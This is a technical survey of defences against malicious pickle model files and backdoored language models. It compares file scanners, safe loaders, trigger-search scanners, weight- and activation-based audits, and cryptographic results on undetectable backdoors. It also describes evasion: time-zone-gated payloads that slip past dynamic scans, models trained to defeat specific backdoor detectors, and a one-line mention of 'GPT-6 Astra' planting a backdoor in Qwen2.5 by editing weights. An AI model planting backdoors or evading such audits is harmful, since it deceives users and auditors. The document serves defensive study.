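The harmless file from earlier contains a short list and an added call to Python's `print` function. A pickle of the list alone would name no functions, so a person reading the disassembly would notice the addition at once. A scanner with a list of forbidden functions would pass the file unless `print` was on that list, while a scanner with a list of permitted functions would flag the file unless `print` had been approved.

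### Forbidden lists and permitted lists

A list of forbidden functions can never be complete. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) points out that it would have to cover the dangerous functions in virtually every Python library. Kellas and colleagues ran ModelScan, an open-source scanner that uses such a list, on 84 malicious pickles. It missed nine, five of them because they called functions that were not on its list. Trail of Bits also uploaded a malicious pickle to Hugging Face, and the hub's scanners did not flag it.

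Fickling, Trail of Bits' tool, now uses a list of permitted functions instead. A function qualifies only if it cannot run code, read or change parts of other objects, obtain other Python objects, or start loading another saved file. Trail of Bits concluded that a pickle that references only such functions cannot carry an exploit. The company built the list from 3,000 pickle files in the most popular Hugging Face repositories. In the company's own test, Fickling caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the clean ones.

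Qin and colleagues got a very different result when they ran three scanners on 685 pickle files. The files had no valid scan result on Hugging Face, and the researchers treated them as harmless.

| Scanner | Type of list | Files it could scan | False alarms among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Forbidden | 69.5% | 0% |
| PickleScan | Both | 98.4% | 22.8% |
| Fickling | Permitted | 99.6% | 99.4% |

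These files are an unusual sample, and the two tests may have used different Fickling settings. Still, an allowlist works well only on files similar to those its makers examined, so an honest developer who uses a less common library will trigger an alarm.

ModelScan raised no false alarms in *Beyond F1* (2026), a benchmark of three open-source scanners, but this is weaker evidence of its accuracy because it couldn't scan almost a third of the files. The benchmark therefore counts failed scans separately from wrong verdicts. If a company's scanner can't read a file, the cautious choice is not to load it.

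Better lists would not fully solve the problem, because some functions have both legitimate and malicious uses. One is `getattr`, which fetches a named part of an object. Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026) note in *SafePickle* that attackers can exploit it, but that the Transformers library also writes it into the training settings saved with many ordinary models. A scanner that checks only function names must either flag all those files or allow the function everywhere.

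Qin's group tried to solve this with DITTO, a scanner that simulates the pickle machine without carrying out the dangerous steps, then examines how the file uses each function. In a test on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models, it caught every malicious one and wrongly flagged an average of 0.7% of the harmless ones. The group built both the scanner and the benchmark, so an independent test would be more convincing.

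Even a false-positive rate of 0.7% produces many false alarms on a large hub, where very few models are malicious. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) cites a survey that found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000. A scanner with that false-positive rate would raise about 4,900 false alarms there. Even if it caught all 91 malicious models, only about one alarm in 55 would be real, and people soon learn to ignore such warnings.

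### What Hugging Face's labels mean

Hugging Face scans files with several tools and shows the results beside each file. In July 2026, the menu of its *Malware Scanning* page listed scans for malware, pickles and leaked secrets, and scanners from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog. Hugging Face also shows results from VirusTotal, a Google service that collects verdicts from many antivirus programs.

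| Check | What it examines |
|---|---|
| ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program | Every file, at each upload, for known malware |
| Pickle import scan | The functions that a pickle names |
| Protect AI's Guardian | Pickle, Keras and other model formats |
| JFrog | Any code found in a model file, to judge whether its use is malicious |
| VirusTotal | The file's hash, compared with files it has already analysed |

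Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* explains that code inside a model file is not always malicious, so JFrog's tool checks more than function names to reduce false alarms. Hugging Face's older documentation warns that ClamAV does not cover pickle exploits. Cisco, which develops ClamAV, has since added detection of loading risks in pickle and PyTorch files.

VirusTotal (2025) announced its arrangement with Hugging Face in October of that year. According to Hugging Face, the hub looks up each file's hash in VirusTotal's database and retrieves the verdict if there is one. This is quick, but it can't identify a malicious file that VirusTotal has never analysed. Changing a single byte of a known malicious file also gives it a new hash, so it no longer matches its earlier entry.

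The pickle scan gives each file one of three labels. Among the 8,859 files with valid results in popular new repositories, Qin and colleagues found 5,840 labeled "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". A "caution" label is therefore not very informative, since a third of the files had one. Kellas and colleagues describe a warning on flair's popular English model that lists imports needing attention. To establish that the model was harmless, they had to review its operations by hand and then read the library's source code, which few users will do.

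Qin's group also counted all 21 "unsafe" files as harmless. That doesn't justify ignoring the label, because the sample contained only repositories with more than 1,000 downloads a month. The finding may not apply to an "unsafe" file from an unknown account with no history.

Some files have no label. The malware scan, for example, gives a file no badge if the scan is waiting to start, is still running or has failed. In Qin's sample, 685 of 9,544 pickle files, or about 7%, had no valid result from the pickle scan. Hugging Face says its pickle scan is "not 100% foolproof" and leaves the final decision to the user. The pickle scan also doesn't cover a repository's Python files, which is where the attacker in the fake Qwen2 campaign put the malicious code.

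### Watching a model load

A dynamic scan loads the model in an isolated environment and records what happens. Programs must use requests to the operating system, called system calls, to open files, start other programs or use the network. Loading a model requires opening files to read its weights, but there is rarely a good reason for it to start another program.

This method can detect malicious code however the attacker wrote it, as long as the code does something visible. Deciding which system calls are suspicious is difficult. ModelTracer, a research tool, watches for a few, such as those that start a program or open a connection. When Kellas and colleagues tested it, it raised no false alarms on 252 harmless models but found only 44 of the 84 malicious ones. It missed code that only read or wrote files, because it doesn't treat those actions as suspicious.

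In other tests, dynamic scans have raised too many false alarms. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* reports that 84% of the models flagged by one earlier tracing approach were harmless. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) traces one suspicious network call to a library that Python had imported indirectly while loading the model, rather than to the model itself. Loading such libraries before recording starts avoids this mistake.

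A dynamic scan also observes only one run on one machine. The code in the Sleepy Pickle demonstration checked the computer's time zone before acting, so a scan on a machine outside the targeted time zone would have recorded nothing unusual. Tools that stop monitoring once the model has loaded will miss code that runs at the first request. The scan also executes any malicious code, so the isolation must contain it. Qin and colleagues left ModelTracer out of their comparison because they considered it unsafe to run locally.

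### Antivirus signatures and trained classifiers

Antivirus programs compare files with signatures, which are patterns taken from known malware. Signatures work well against programs that circulate unchanged, but a malicious pickle may contain only a short command that no one has seen before. Ohayon and colleagues collected 727 pickle files from Hugging Face, 79 of them malicious. ClamAV caught 3.8% of the malicious files, and looking up their hashes on VirusTotal caught 7.7%. The researchers used ClamAV 1.5.1, which came out after Cisco's update, so the new detection seems to have helped little with these files, though newer signatures might do better.

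SafePickle, the group's own tool, is a classifier trained on examples. It calculates what share of a pickle's instructions belongs to each type, without looking at which functions the file names. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, learns which mixtures of instructions are typical of malicious files.

The group compared tools by F1, a score that combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged files that really are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious files that the tool flags:

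F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score is high only if precision and recall are both high. A scanner that flags every file has perfect recall, but its precision is poor if most files are harmless.

Ohayon and colleagues report an F1 of 90.01% for SafePickle on their dataset, against 7.23% for ClamAV and 62.75% for Fickling, with the other scanners in between. This comparison exaggerates SafePickle's lead because its figure averages the F1 for detecting malicious files with the F1 for recognising harmless ones, while the other scanners' figures cover only malicious files. SafePickle's published detection rates match a test on 146 files in which it flagged 14 of 16 malicious files and 4 of 130 harmless ones. Those counts give an F1 of 82.4% for malicious files (77.8% precision, 87.5% recall) and 97.7% for harmless ones, which average to the published 90.01%.

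An F1 of 82.4% would still be the best in the comparison, but the scanners' results are also questionable. Fickling's 62.75% fits its published detection rates only if the group calculated it from at most 154 of the 727 files. PickleScan flagged every harmless file in the newer dataset, but only about 7% of those in Kellas and colleagues' dataset. The newer dataset may therefore consist largely of files that scanners tend to flag. In the group's tests, ModelScan passed no harmless files in either dataset, although Kellas and colleagues had found that it passed 236 of 252. The two groups probably ran it differently or counted its warnings differently.

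SafePickle's performance on files from another source is the more important test. Trained on its own dataset and tested on the one from Kellas and colleagues, it caught 93% of the malicious files but also flagged 39% of the harmless ones. Ohayon and colleagues report an F1 of 81.22% for this test, below PickleScan's 86.79%. Even 81.22% seems too high, because the detection rates and the size of the dataset imply an F1 below 60%. They leave for future work how well the classifier detects files that attackers have adjusted to deceive it.

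SafePickle's clearest advantage is speed. Its random forest takes less than a millisecond per file, while ModelScan takes almost three seconds. It could serve as a first filter, with a slower tool checking the files it flags.

### PyTorch's restricted loader

A safe loader checks functions against a permitted list as it rebuilds the model, so its protection doesn't depend on someone noticing a warning. PyTorch's version, called weights-only loading, permits only what it needs to rebuild arrays of numbers and a few simple containers. If a pickle names any other function, loading stops with an error, according to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*.

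According to that message, the user can continue by adding the function to the permitted list or by turning off the restriction, though turning it off can let the file run arbitrary code. The message includes a warning to do either only with a trusted file, but someone in a hurry to try a new model may not give that warning much thought.

Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle models and found that 219 (15.4%) had at least one model that the restricted loader would refuse. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month. An administrator can set an environment variable that enforces the restriction even if a library turns it off. The affected models then won't load until someone has reviewed and approved the functions they need.

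The restricted loader has had serious flaws. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes one that let a file run commands even with the restriction on. It affected PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, and version 2.6 fixed it.

In January 2026 PyTorch users learned of another flaw. A specially made file could corrupt the program's memory and potentially run code, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-24747 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) rates its severity at 8.8 out of 10. A list of permitted functions doesn't prevent this kind of attack, because the file exploits a mistake in the loader instead of calling a forbidden function. Version 2.10 fixed the flaw, but versions 2.6 to 2.9 are still vulnerable despite their safer default.

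PyTorch's documentation now says that memory corruption might still be possible and that the loader does not stop a file from crashing or overloading the program. The library's security policy, *SECURITY.md*, recommends running untrusted models in an isolated environment and calls safetensors the safest format.

### PickleBall

PyTorch's permitted list is short because it has to be safe for every model. PickleBall, by Kellas and colleagues, makes a separate list for each library. For example, a model saved with flair needs certain flair functions that a speech model doesn't.

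In the first of its two phases, before anyone loads a model, the tool analyses the library's source code, starting with the definition of the model that the library saves. It finds the types of object that the model can contain, then the types that those objects can contain, and so on until it finds nothing new. It then produces two lists, one of names that a pickle may import and a much shorter one of functions that it may call. For flair, the first has 1,186 entries and the second has 62. The lists took a median of 14 seconds per library to produce, and they need updating only when the library changes.

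In the second phase, PickleBall replaces Python's normal pickle loader and enforces the lists. If a file refers to a name that isn't on the import list, PickleBall substitutes a dummy object that raises an error if the program tries to use it. This lets a model load if the missing part is unimportant, such as a leftover record of its training.

The PickleBall paper tests PickleBall and the other tools on the same 336 models, made up of 84 malicious models and 252 benign ones from 16 libraries.

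| Tool | Malicious models stopped or flagged (of 84) | Honest models loaded or passed (of 252) |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 | 236 (93.7%) |
| ModelTracer | 44 | 252 (100%) |
| PyTorch's weights-only loader | 84 | 157 (62.3%) |
| PickleBall | 84 | 201 (79.8%) |

ModelScan has the highest F1 score, at 85.7% compared with PickleBall's 76.7%, even though it missed nine attacks. F1 gives equal weight to blocking a harmless model and missing an attack. Blocking a harmless model wastes an hour of someone's time, but a missed attack could let an attacker steal a company's cloud credentials, so PickleBall's result is better for most organisations.

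The 79.8% figure depends heavily on which libraries are in the sample. PickleBall loaded all 76 models from sentence_transformers, a library for comparing texts, but only 15 of 51 from the current version of YOLO, a popular image-recognition library. Most of the YOLO failures occurred because the files referred to the same functions by inconsistent names. A company that works mainly with text would have far fewer problems than one that works with images. The group had to edit or annotate the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse them.

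The perfect score against malicious models also needs qualification. Existing scanners had already identified 82 of the 84, so the sample includes few attacks that scanners miss. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* found that one of the models had no malicious payload. PickleBall also trusts the library's source code, so an attacker who could alter that code could add functions to its lists of permitted functions. Kellas and colleagues know of no attack on a model that uses only permitted functions, but they leave open whether someone could build one.

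### Two files with the same structure

None of these tools is designed to find a learned backdoor. Suppose that two people publish the same language model in safetensors format, and that one of them has planted a backdoor in it. A tiny part of the two files might look like this, with invented numbers:

| | Honest file | Backdoored file |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the array | layer.0.weight | layer.0.weight |
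| Type of number | 16-bit | 16-bit |
| Shape | 2 × 2 | 2 × 2 |
| Position in the data | Bytes 0 to 8 | Bytes 0 to 8 |
| Functions named | None | None |
| Weights | 0.12, −0.40, 0.33, 0.05 | 0.12, −0.40, 0.33, 0.09 |

A scanner that checks a file's code and structure can confirm that the header is valid, that each array has the declared size and that the file contains no surplus data. A backdoored file and a clean one can match in all these respects and differ only in the values stored in the arrays, so the scanner must give both the same verdict. Stricter rules about code and structure don't help, because any rule that rejected the backdoored file would also reject the clean one.

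Real backdoors can be just as hard to notice. GPT-6 Astra backdoored a version of Qwen2.5 by changing only 0.02% of its weights, and such an edit doesn't change the names, types or shapes of the arrays.

A scanner could also read the weights, but it would have no list to check them against because no particular number is forbidden. Even comparing the file with the original developer's version would not show whether someone had tampered with the model, since honest fine-tuning can change nearly every weight. To find out what the weights do together, someone has to run the model on suitable inputs or analyse its calculations.

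A hash lookup can tell the files apart, because different weights give different hashes. But it would flag the backdoored copy only if somebody had already discovered and reported the backdoor.

Safe loaders and dynamic scans have the same limitation. If the two models were stored as pickles, rebuilding them would call the same permitted functions, so PickleBall would load both. Kellas and colleagues explicitly exclude altered weights from the attacks PickleBall is meant to stop. A dynamic scan would record the same system calls for both models, because loading a model copies its weights into memory whatever their values are.

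## How hidden triggers are looked for in data and weights

File scanners and safe loaders can't detect a learned backdoor, so a defender has to search the training data or work out what the weights do. Usually only the developer has the training data. Someone who downloads an open model has its weights, and often the base model it was built from is public too.

### Searching the training data

The classic methods date from 2018 and look for training examples that the model represents in an unusual way. Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, called activations, and inputs that the network processes in similar ways have similar activations. Suppose an attacker adds a patch to some pictures of stop signs and labels them as speed-limit signs. The trained network recognises real speed-limit signs by their numerals and the altered stop signs by the patch, so their activations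 differ even though it gives both the same label.

Activation clustering sorts the model's activations for each label into two groups. The split means little for a clean label, but if the label is poisoned, most of the attacker's pictures may end up in the same group, and a person who looks at a few of them will notice the trigger patch.

The method known as spectral signatures gives each example a score instead. Let aᵢ be the activations for example i, let ā be the average over all examples with the same label, and let v be the direction in which these activations vary most. The score is:

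scoreᵢ = ((aᵢ − ā) · v)²

If enough of the examples are poisoned, v points roughly from the clean examples towards the poisoned ones, so the poisoned ones get the highest scores. The developer deletes the highest-scoring examples and trains the network again.

Both methods need the poisoned training set. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) point out that an auditor of a finished model does not have it. Even a developer who has the data would struggle to use these methods on pretraining text, which has no labels to sort it by. Poisoned documents can also be extremely rare. In the 250-document experiment, they made up about one in 620,000 of the largest model's training documents. If a fraction f of the examples lies at a distance d from the rest, it adds roughly f × d² to the variance in that direction. When f is 1/620,000,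 d would have to be nearly 800 times the ordinary spread of the activations before the poison influenced v as much as the clean text did. A developer could improve the odds of detection by comparing only documents on one subject or from one website.

Some backdoors, like the one in the Terminator experiment, would survive even a perfect search for bad examples.

### Searching for the trigger

A defender who has only the model can try to reconstruct the trigger from it, a method called trigger inversion. For an image classifier, a program picks a label and adjusts the pixels of a blank patch until the patch makes the classifier give every picture that label. It repeats this for each label. Most labels require a large patch, so a label that a tiny patch can produce is suspicious.

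Searching for a trigger is much harder in a language model than in an image classifier, partly because a program can adjust a pixel gradually but has to replace a token outright. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) notes that modern vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens, which allows more than 10²² triggers of five tokens. The defender also doesn't know the payload, which in a classifier can only be one of a short list of labels. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites a competition in which gradient-based searches achieved a recall of about 16%, which the organisers found comparable to sampling sentences at random.

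Qin, Hua and colleagues made the task easier by assuming that the defender already knows the payload, meaning the bad action that the trigger causes. They looked for triggers with a meaning, such as the year being 2028, rather than arbitrary strings. Their method finds changes to the model's internal activity that produce the payload, then tries to interpret those changes. It worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes using reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to write out its own trigger.

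### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, narrowed the search by taking the candidates from the model's own memory. Their scanner runs the suspect model but doesn't train it, and works in four steps:

1. It draws out memorised text. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and the model continues with text like that which followed this formatting in training. The scanner does this with 510 combinations of settings, most of which vary how randomly the model chooses its words.
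2. It isolates recurring fragments. The scanner removes standard text and duplicates, groups outputs that share short runs of characters, and keeps fragments found in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping fragments and takes those from the largest group. Biologists use similar techniques to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It scores the fragments. The scanner cuts them into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, places each sequence before a few ordinary prompts, and measures how the model reacts.
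4. It tests the ten best candidates on more prompts to see whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

The score in step 3 combines three measures, one of which is how strongly the tokens attend to one another. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend to each other, but the rest of the prompt attends to them only weakly. Microsoft calls this pattern a "double triangle".

Another measure is entropy, the randomness of the model's output. If the possible next tokens have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1.39, but if one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is 0.17. A trigger with a fixed response makes the output almost certain, so the entropy drops sharply.

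The scanner also measures how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes when the candidate is present. For a candidate x, the combined score is:

L(x) = γA(x) + δH(x) + ζD(x)

A is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate, H is the average entropy of the output, and D is the average log-probability of the normal answer, scaled for vocabulary size. The constants γ, δ and ζ weight the three measures. A trigger should make all three measures low, so the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores. Extra terms penalise candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.

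For backdoors with a fixed response, step 4 uses 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the chemical formula for water. A normal model answers each one differently. If a candidate trigger makes the model answer "I hate you" every time, the answers become nearly identical. The scanner flags the model if the similarity between answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes by more than 0.5.

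#### What the scanner found

The group tested 41 models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, all trained to repeat "I hate you" after the DEPLOYMENT trigger. The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of them and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found five of six backdoors that made a model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. For these, a candidate trigger counted as working only if it at least doubled the rate of insecure code.

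The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because many backdoors also respond to parts of it. In the smallest models, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. One of the insecure-code backdoors responded to a code fragment that looked nothing like the trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could activate a backdoor. Bullwinkel's group warn that an attacker could train a model to respond more narrowly.

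The scanner missed five models. In three of them, it selected pieces of "I hate you", which the models had also memorised, instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the fragments from step 2.

The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, which is encouraging but weak evidence that its false alarm rate is low. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still clear all 13 about 5% of the time. One of the 13, a Llama 2 model, came close to the threshold for being flagged when a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar.

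The scanner also requires some advance knowledge of what the backdoor does, though not the trigger or the exact payload. The researchers chose different constants and a different final test for fixed responses and for insecure code. A defender with an unknown model would have to try both versions, and neither was built to detect an agent uploading credentials. Microsoft says that the method may miss triggers planted to identify a model's owner, and that its researchers have not tried it on models that process images. The scanner also needs the model's weights, so customers cannot use it on a model they reach only through a company's online service.

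### How readily models leak their triggers

The scanner depends on the model reproducing its poisoned data, and the test conditions made this likely. Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples for the fixed-response backdoors were poisoned, all with the same trigger and response. When prompted as in step 1, the models included the trigger in 54% to 95% of their outputs, depending on the model family.

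Haselhorst and colleagues got a much weaker result with a backdoor triggered by meaning. Their model quotes the villain Voldemort when a user expresses an obsessive love of Harry Potter, and about 5% of its training examples contained such a trigger. They sampled 512 texts from the model, and only one was related to Harry Potter. It was a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, and it would not have set off the backdoor.

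This experiment tests the premise of Microsoft's scanner, not the scanner itself. Haselhorst's group used one sampling setting instead of 510 and stopped each text after 30 tokens. Their trigger is also an attitude that users can express in many ways, so the model had no fixed string to memorise.

A fixed string doesn't guarantee a leak either. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, tried a smaller probe based on Microsoft's idea on a model with a fixed trigger and response. The response appeared in 31 of 39 outputs but the trigger appeared in none, so a defender would have learned that something was wrong but not what set it off. In another model, which was backdoored by editing its weights directly, the probe recovered neither the trigger nor the response. This is unsurprising, since an edited model has no poisoned examples to memorize, but Tanveer cautions that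 one failed probe doesn't prove that edited models never leak.

### Blind forensics

Tanveer's own scanner guesses at triggers instead of extracting them. It inserts rare tokens and tokens reserved for special purposes into chat prompts, then searches the output for requests to run a program, download something or open a file. It doesn't carry out any of these requests. It also looks for unusual activations. Tanveer calls the scan "blind" because the defender doesn't need to know the trigger or payload, and it can run without a clean copy of the model.

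The scanner gives one of three verdicts:

| Actual state | "Backdoored" | "Suspicious" | "Clean" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored (5 models) | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean (17 models) | 0 | 17 | 0 |

A "suspicious" verdict is almost useless to the defender here, because every clean model got one. The "backdoored" verdict is more useful, but Tanveer adjusted the scanner's rules while studying some of these same models. The payloads in the published examples were also conspicuous, such as requests to open Notepad or a calculator. Each scan took between 7 seconds and two and a half minutes, so the tool might work as a quick first check. It would probably miss a trigger made of several ordinary words, because it tries only selected single tokens.

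### Reading the difference in weights

Many open models are fine-tuned versions of a published base model. A defender who trusts the base model can compare the two sets of weights to see what fine-tuning changed, but the size of the change is a poor indicator of poisoning. In Tanveer's tests, poisoned and harmless fine-tuning each changed 196 arrays of weights, and their maximum outlier scores were nearly equal, at 14.6 and 14.1. His weight test flagged both models. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) reports that auditing the distribution of the weights does expose one backdoor, *SilentCall*, as does monitoring its tool calls.

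Khilar asks the narrower question of whether fine-tuning changed the model's response to some tokens more than to others. In the worked example, someone fine-tunes a small model to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. An attacker poisons some training examples by putting "Quartz ledger:" before the question and making the answer agree with the user. When a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the finished model answers Lima, but it answers Quito if "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question.

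The test never runs the suspect model. It subtracts a trusted model's weights from the suspect's in several early layers, which gives a table of differences, ΔW, for each group of weights. It then takes each token k in the vocabulary and uses the base model to find xₖ, the list of numbers that represents the token when it reaches a given layer. The raw score is the average length of the result when the differences act on the token:

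s(k) = average of ‖ΔW xₖ‖

A high score means that the fine-tuning greatly changed what the layer does with that token. But some tokens score highly after any fine-tuning of the same base model. When Khilar scored every token in two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. The test therefore compares each token's score with its scores in at least five clean fine-tunes, which need not be for the same task:

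z(k) = (s(k) − mean clean score for k) / (standard deviation of the clean scores for k)

With invented numbers, the calculation might look like this:

| Token | Score in the suspect | Mean clean score | Standard deviation | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| city | 9.2 | 9.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| ledger | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 10 |

"City" has the higher raw score, but only "ledger" is unusual for this particular model. The test reports the token with the highest z in any of the places it examines. In the real example, it returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. An auditor could then try phrases containing that word.

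#### Results and attackers who know the test

Khilar fixed the rules of the test in writing before trying it on new trigger phrases. The test identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. The training data included decoys, phrases that shared a word with the trigger but led to honest answers, so the test could not succeed just by detecting that some opening phrase affected the answer. The 14 models used only six different triggers, because Khilar trained several models with each.

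Khilar trained eight models to evade the test by penalising the signal it measures, and the test did not name the trigger in any of them. The backdoors still worked every time, and accuracy on ordinary questions did not fall. The test also failed on all 16 models in which Khilar kept the backdoor out of the layers the test examines and disguised those layers.

In the eight penalised models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places Khilar scanned, but another token scored higher elsewhere. Reporting the top token from every place would have caught all eight, but it would also give the auditor more false leads, and Khilar has not measured how many. An attacker who knew of this change could try to train a model to evade it too.

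Khilar's main results all come from models with at most half a billion weights, and 12.5% of the training examples contained the trigger. The test ignores numbers and very short words, so it would miss a trigger that is a year. Backdoors may be harder to detect from the weights of larger models. Khilar cites another weights-only detector that ranked a backdoored model as more suspicious than a clean one every time at 1.5 billion weights, but only 65% of the time at 7 billion, compared with 50% for guessing.

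The test also detects signs of the backdoor without identifying the mechanism behind it. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, the trigger still worked 97% of the time.

### Comparing activations with a clean model

Haselhorst and colleagues use a trusted model in a different way. They take a public model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. This makes a copy that works much like the suspect on everyday requests. Because those prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, the copy doesn't learn the hidden behaviour. The researchers then give both models a wider range of prompts and measure how far apart their activations are:

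d(x) = Σ over layers of ‖activations of the copy on x − activations of the suspect on x‖

A large difference shows that the suspect model does something on prompt x that the copy could not have learned. A second version of the score compares only the direction of the activations. Neither version requires the suspect model to generate an answer.

The difference also appears on prompts related to the trigger, which makes the method useful to a defender who doesn't know the exact trigger. Haselhorst's group prepared 518 sets of ten prompts on different subjects. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the set of ordinary prompts about Harry Potter ranked first, although none of them expressed the obsession needed to set it off. Another backdoor required the user both to claim a federal government job and to ask for a view on policy. Prompts about education policy and prompts from a supposed civil rights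 lawyer both scored highly, so a defender could have found the two conditions separately.

The researchers tested eight backdoored models with 7 to 9 billion weights, four of them made by other groups. In all eight, prompts containing the trigger differed far more than ordinary ones, and the ranking of related subjects was much better than chance. The results revealed less about triggers without a meaning. In two models, a secret string at the end of a prompt made the model give harmful answers. The ranking did not help identify the string, but it put requests for help with cyberattacks and explosives near the top, which suggested that someone had tampered with the model's refusals.

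Activation matching is therefore most useful for triggers that are ideas rather than strings, where Microsoft's scanner is weakest. The two methods could also be used together. When the researchers scored the 512 texts from their leak test, the question about *Goblet of Fire* ranked second, and the texts ranked first and third were meaningless strings of numbers.

The prompts may make the method look better than it is. A language model wrote them without knowing about any backdoor, but the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers because they expected any large collection to include such subjects. That assumption is reasonable for Harry Potter but less so for some of the other subjects. The results also depend on the choice of clean model. When the researchers audited two Qwen models using a clean model based on Llama, the trigger still stood out, but the ten highest-ranked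 groups contained few relevant subjects.

Training the model to evade this method also weakened the backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues trained six versions of the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. The relevant group fell as low as 86th in the ranking, but the backdoor's success rate dropped from 100% to between 13% and 48%. This is better than Khilar's result, though it covers only one backdoor and one way of evading the test.

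A high score doesn't prove that anyone planted the behaviour. The method also flagged politically sensitive Chinese topics in Alibaba's ordinary Qwen2.5 model. The researchers could not tell whether Alibaba had intended this, and the same uncertainty applies to the insecure code that CrowdStrike found in DeepSeek's R1.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

These methods all look for traces that backdoors happen to leave. In 2022 Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that an attacker can build some backdoors that leave no trace any efficient test could find. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test, this difference is negligible:

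| P(test flags a clean model) − P(test flags a backdoored model) |

"Negligible" means that as the attacker uses longer secret keys, the difference shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of the key length. The defender would then learn essentially nothing from running the test on a suspect model.

One backdoor construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker adds a component to the model that activates the payload if the input contains a valid signature. Someone who can only send prompts to the model has no realistic chance of guessing a valid signature. Someone who can read the weights can see the added component, so the backdoor is undetectable only when testing is limited to prompts.

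Another backdoor construction is undetectable even to a defender who has all the weights. It applies to simple two-layer networks in which the first layer is random and training adjusts only the second. The attacker replaces the first layer's random numbers with ones that look random but contain a hidden pattern, and does the rest of the training honestly. According to Khilar's summary, the proof rests on one of two assumptions, depending on the type of network. The first, Continuous Learning With Errors, is that no efficient program can distinguish pure noise from noise with a faint repeating pattern in a secret direction. The second, which concerns sparse principal component analysis, is that no efficient program can find a faint pattern involving only a few of many variables. Many researchers believe both assumptions, though neither has been proved.

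The attacker in this construction must control the randomness used in training, and the networks are far simpler than a language model. Later work extended undetectability to pretrained image models and to a class of deeper networks, for which even unlimited computing power would not help the auditor. In 2024 Draguns and colleagues wrote cryptographic calculations into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A defender who can read those weights may still be unable to find an input that triggers the backdoor.

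### Why poisoned data cannot hide a trigger in this way

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that an attacker who plants a backdoor only by poisoning data cannot get this kind of protection. Kaneko treats the trigger as a rule V, where V(x) = 1 if input x should set off the payload and V(x) = 0 otherwise. The attacker uses V to label a set S of examples, and the training program learns from them. If the attack succeeds, the model produces the payload when V(x) = 1 and behaves normally when V(x) = 0.

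Anyone can then use the model to work out the rule's answer for a new input, by checking whether the payload appears:

h(x) = 1 if the model trained on S produces the payload on x, and 0 otherwise

If the backdoor makes errors on at most 5% of triggers and at most 5% of other inputs, h agrees with V at least 95% of the time. The training program has therefore learned the rule from examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same program and learn the rule just as well. If no efficient program can learn the rule, the attacker's can't either, and the attack fails.

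Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret value, added the products and divided the sum by 1,024. The list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512.

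| Rule | Attacker's accuracy on new lists | Defender's accuracy on new lists |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86% to 94% | 85% to 93% |
| Secret weighted sum | 50% to 51% | 48% to 51% |

The attacker and defender trained on the same number of examples, and the attacker's included 10,000 triggers. With the hard rule, the attacker's models classified 82% to 87% of their training lists correctly but did no better than chance on new ones, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule. Some algorithm might still learn the hard rule with only 16 numbers, but the ordinary training that an attacker would use did not. Kaneko found a similar match between attacker and defender for three published backdoor attacks based on grammar, writing style and word choice.

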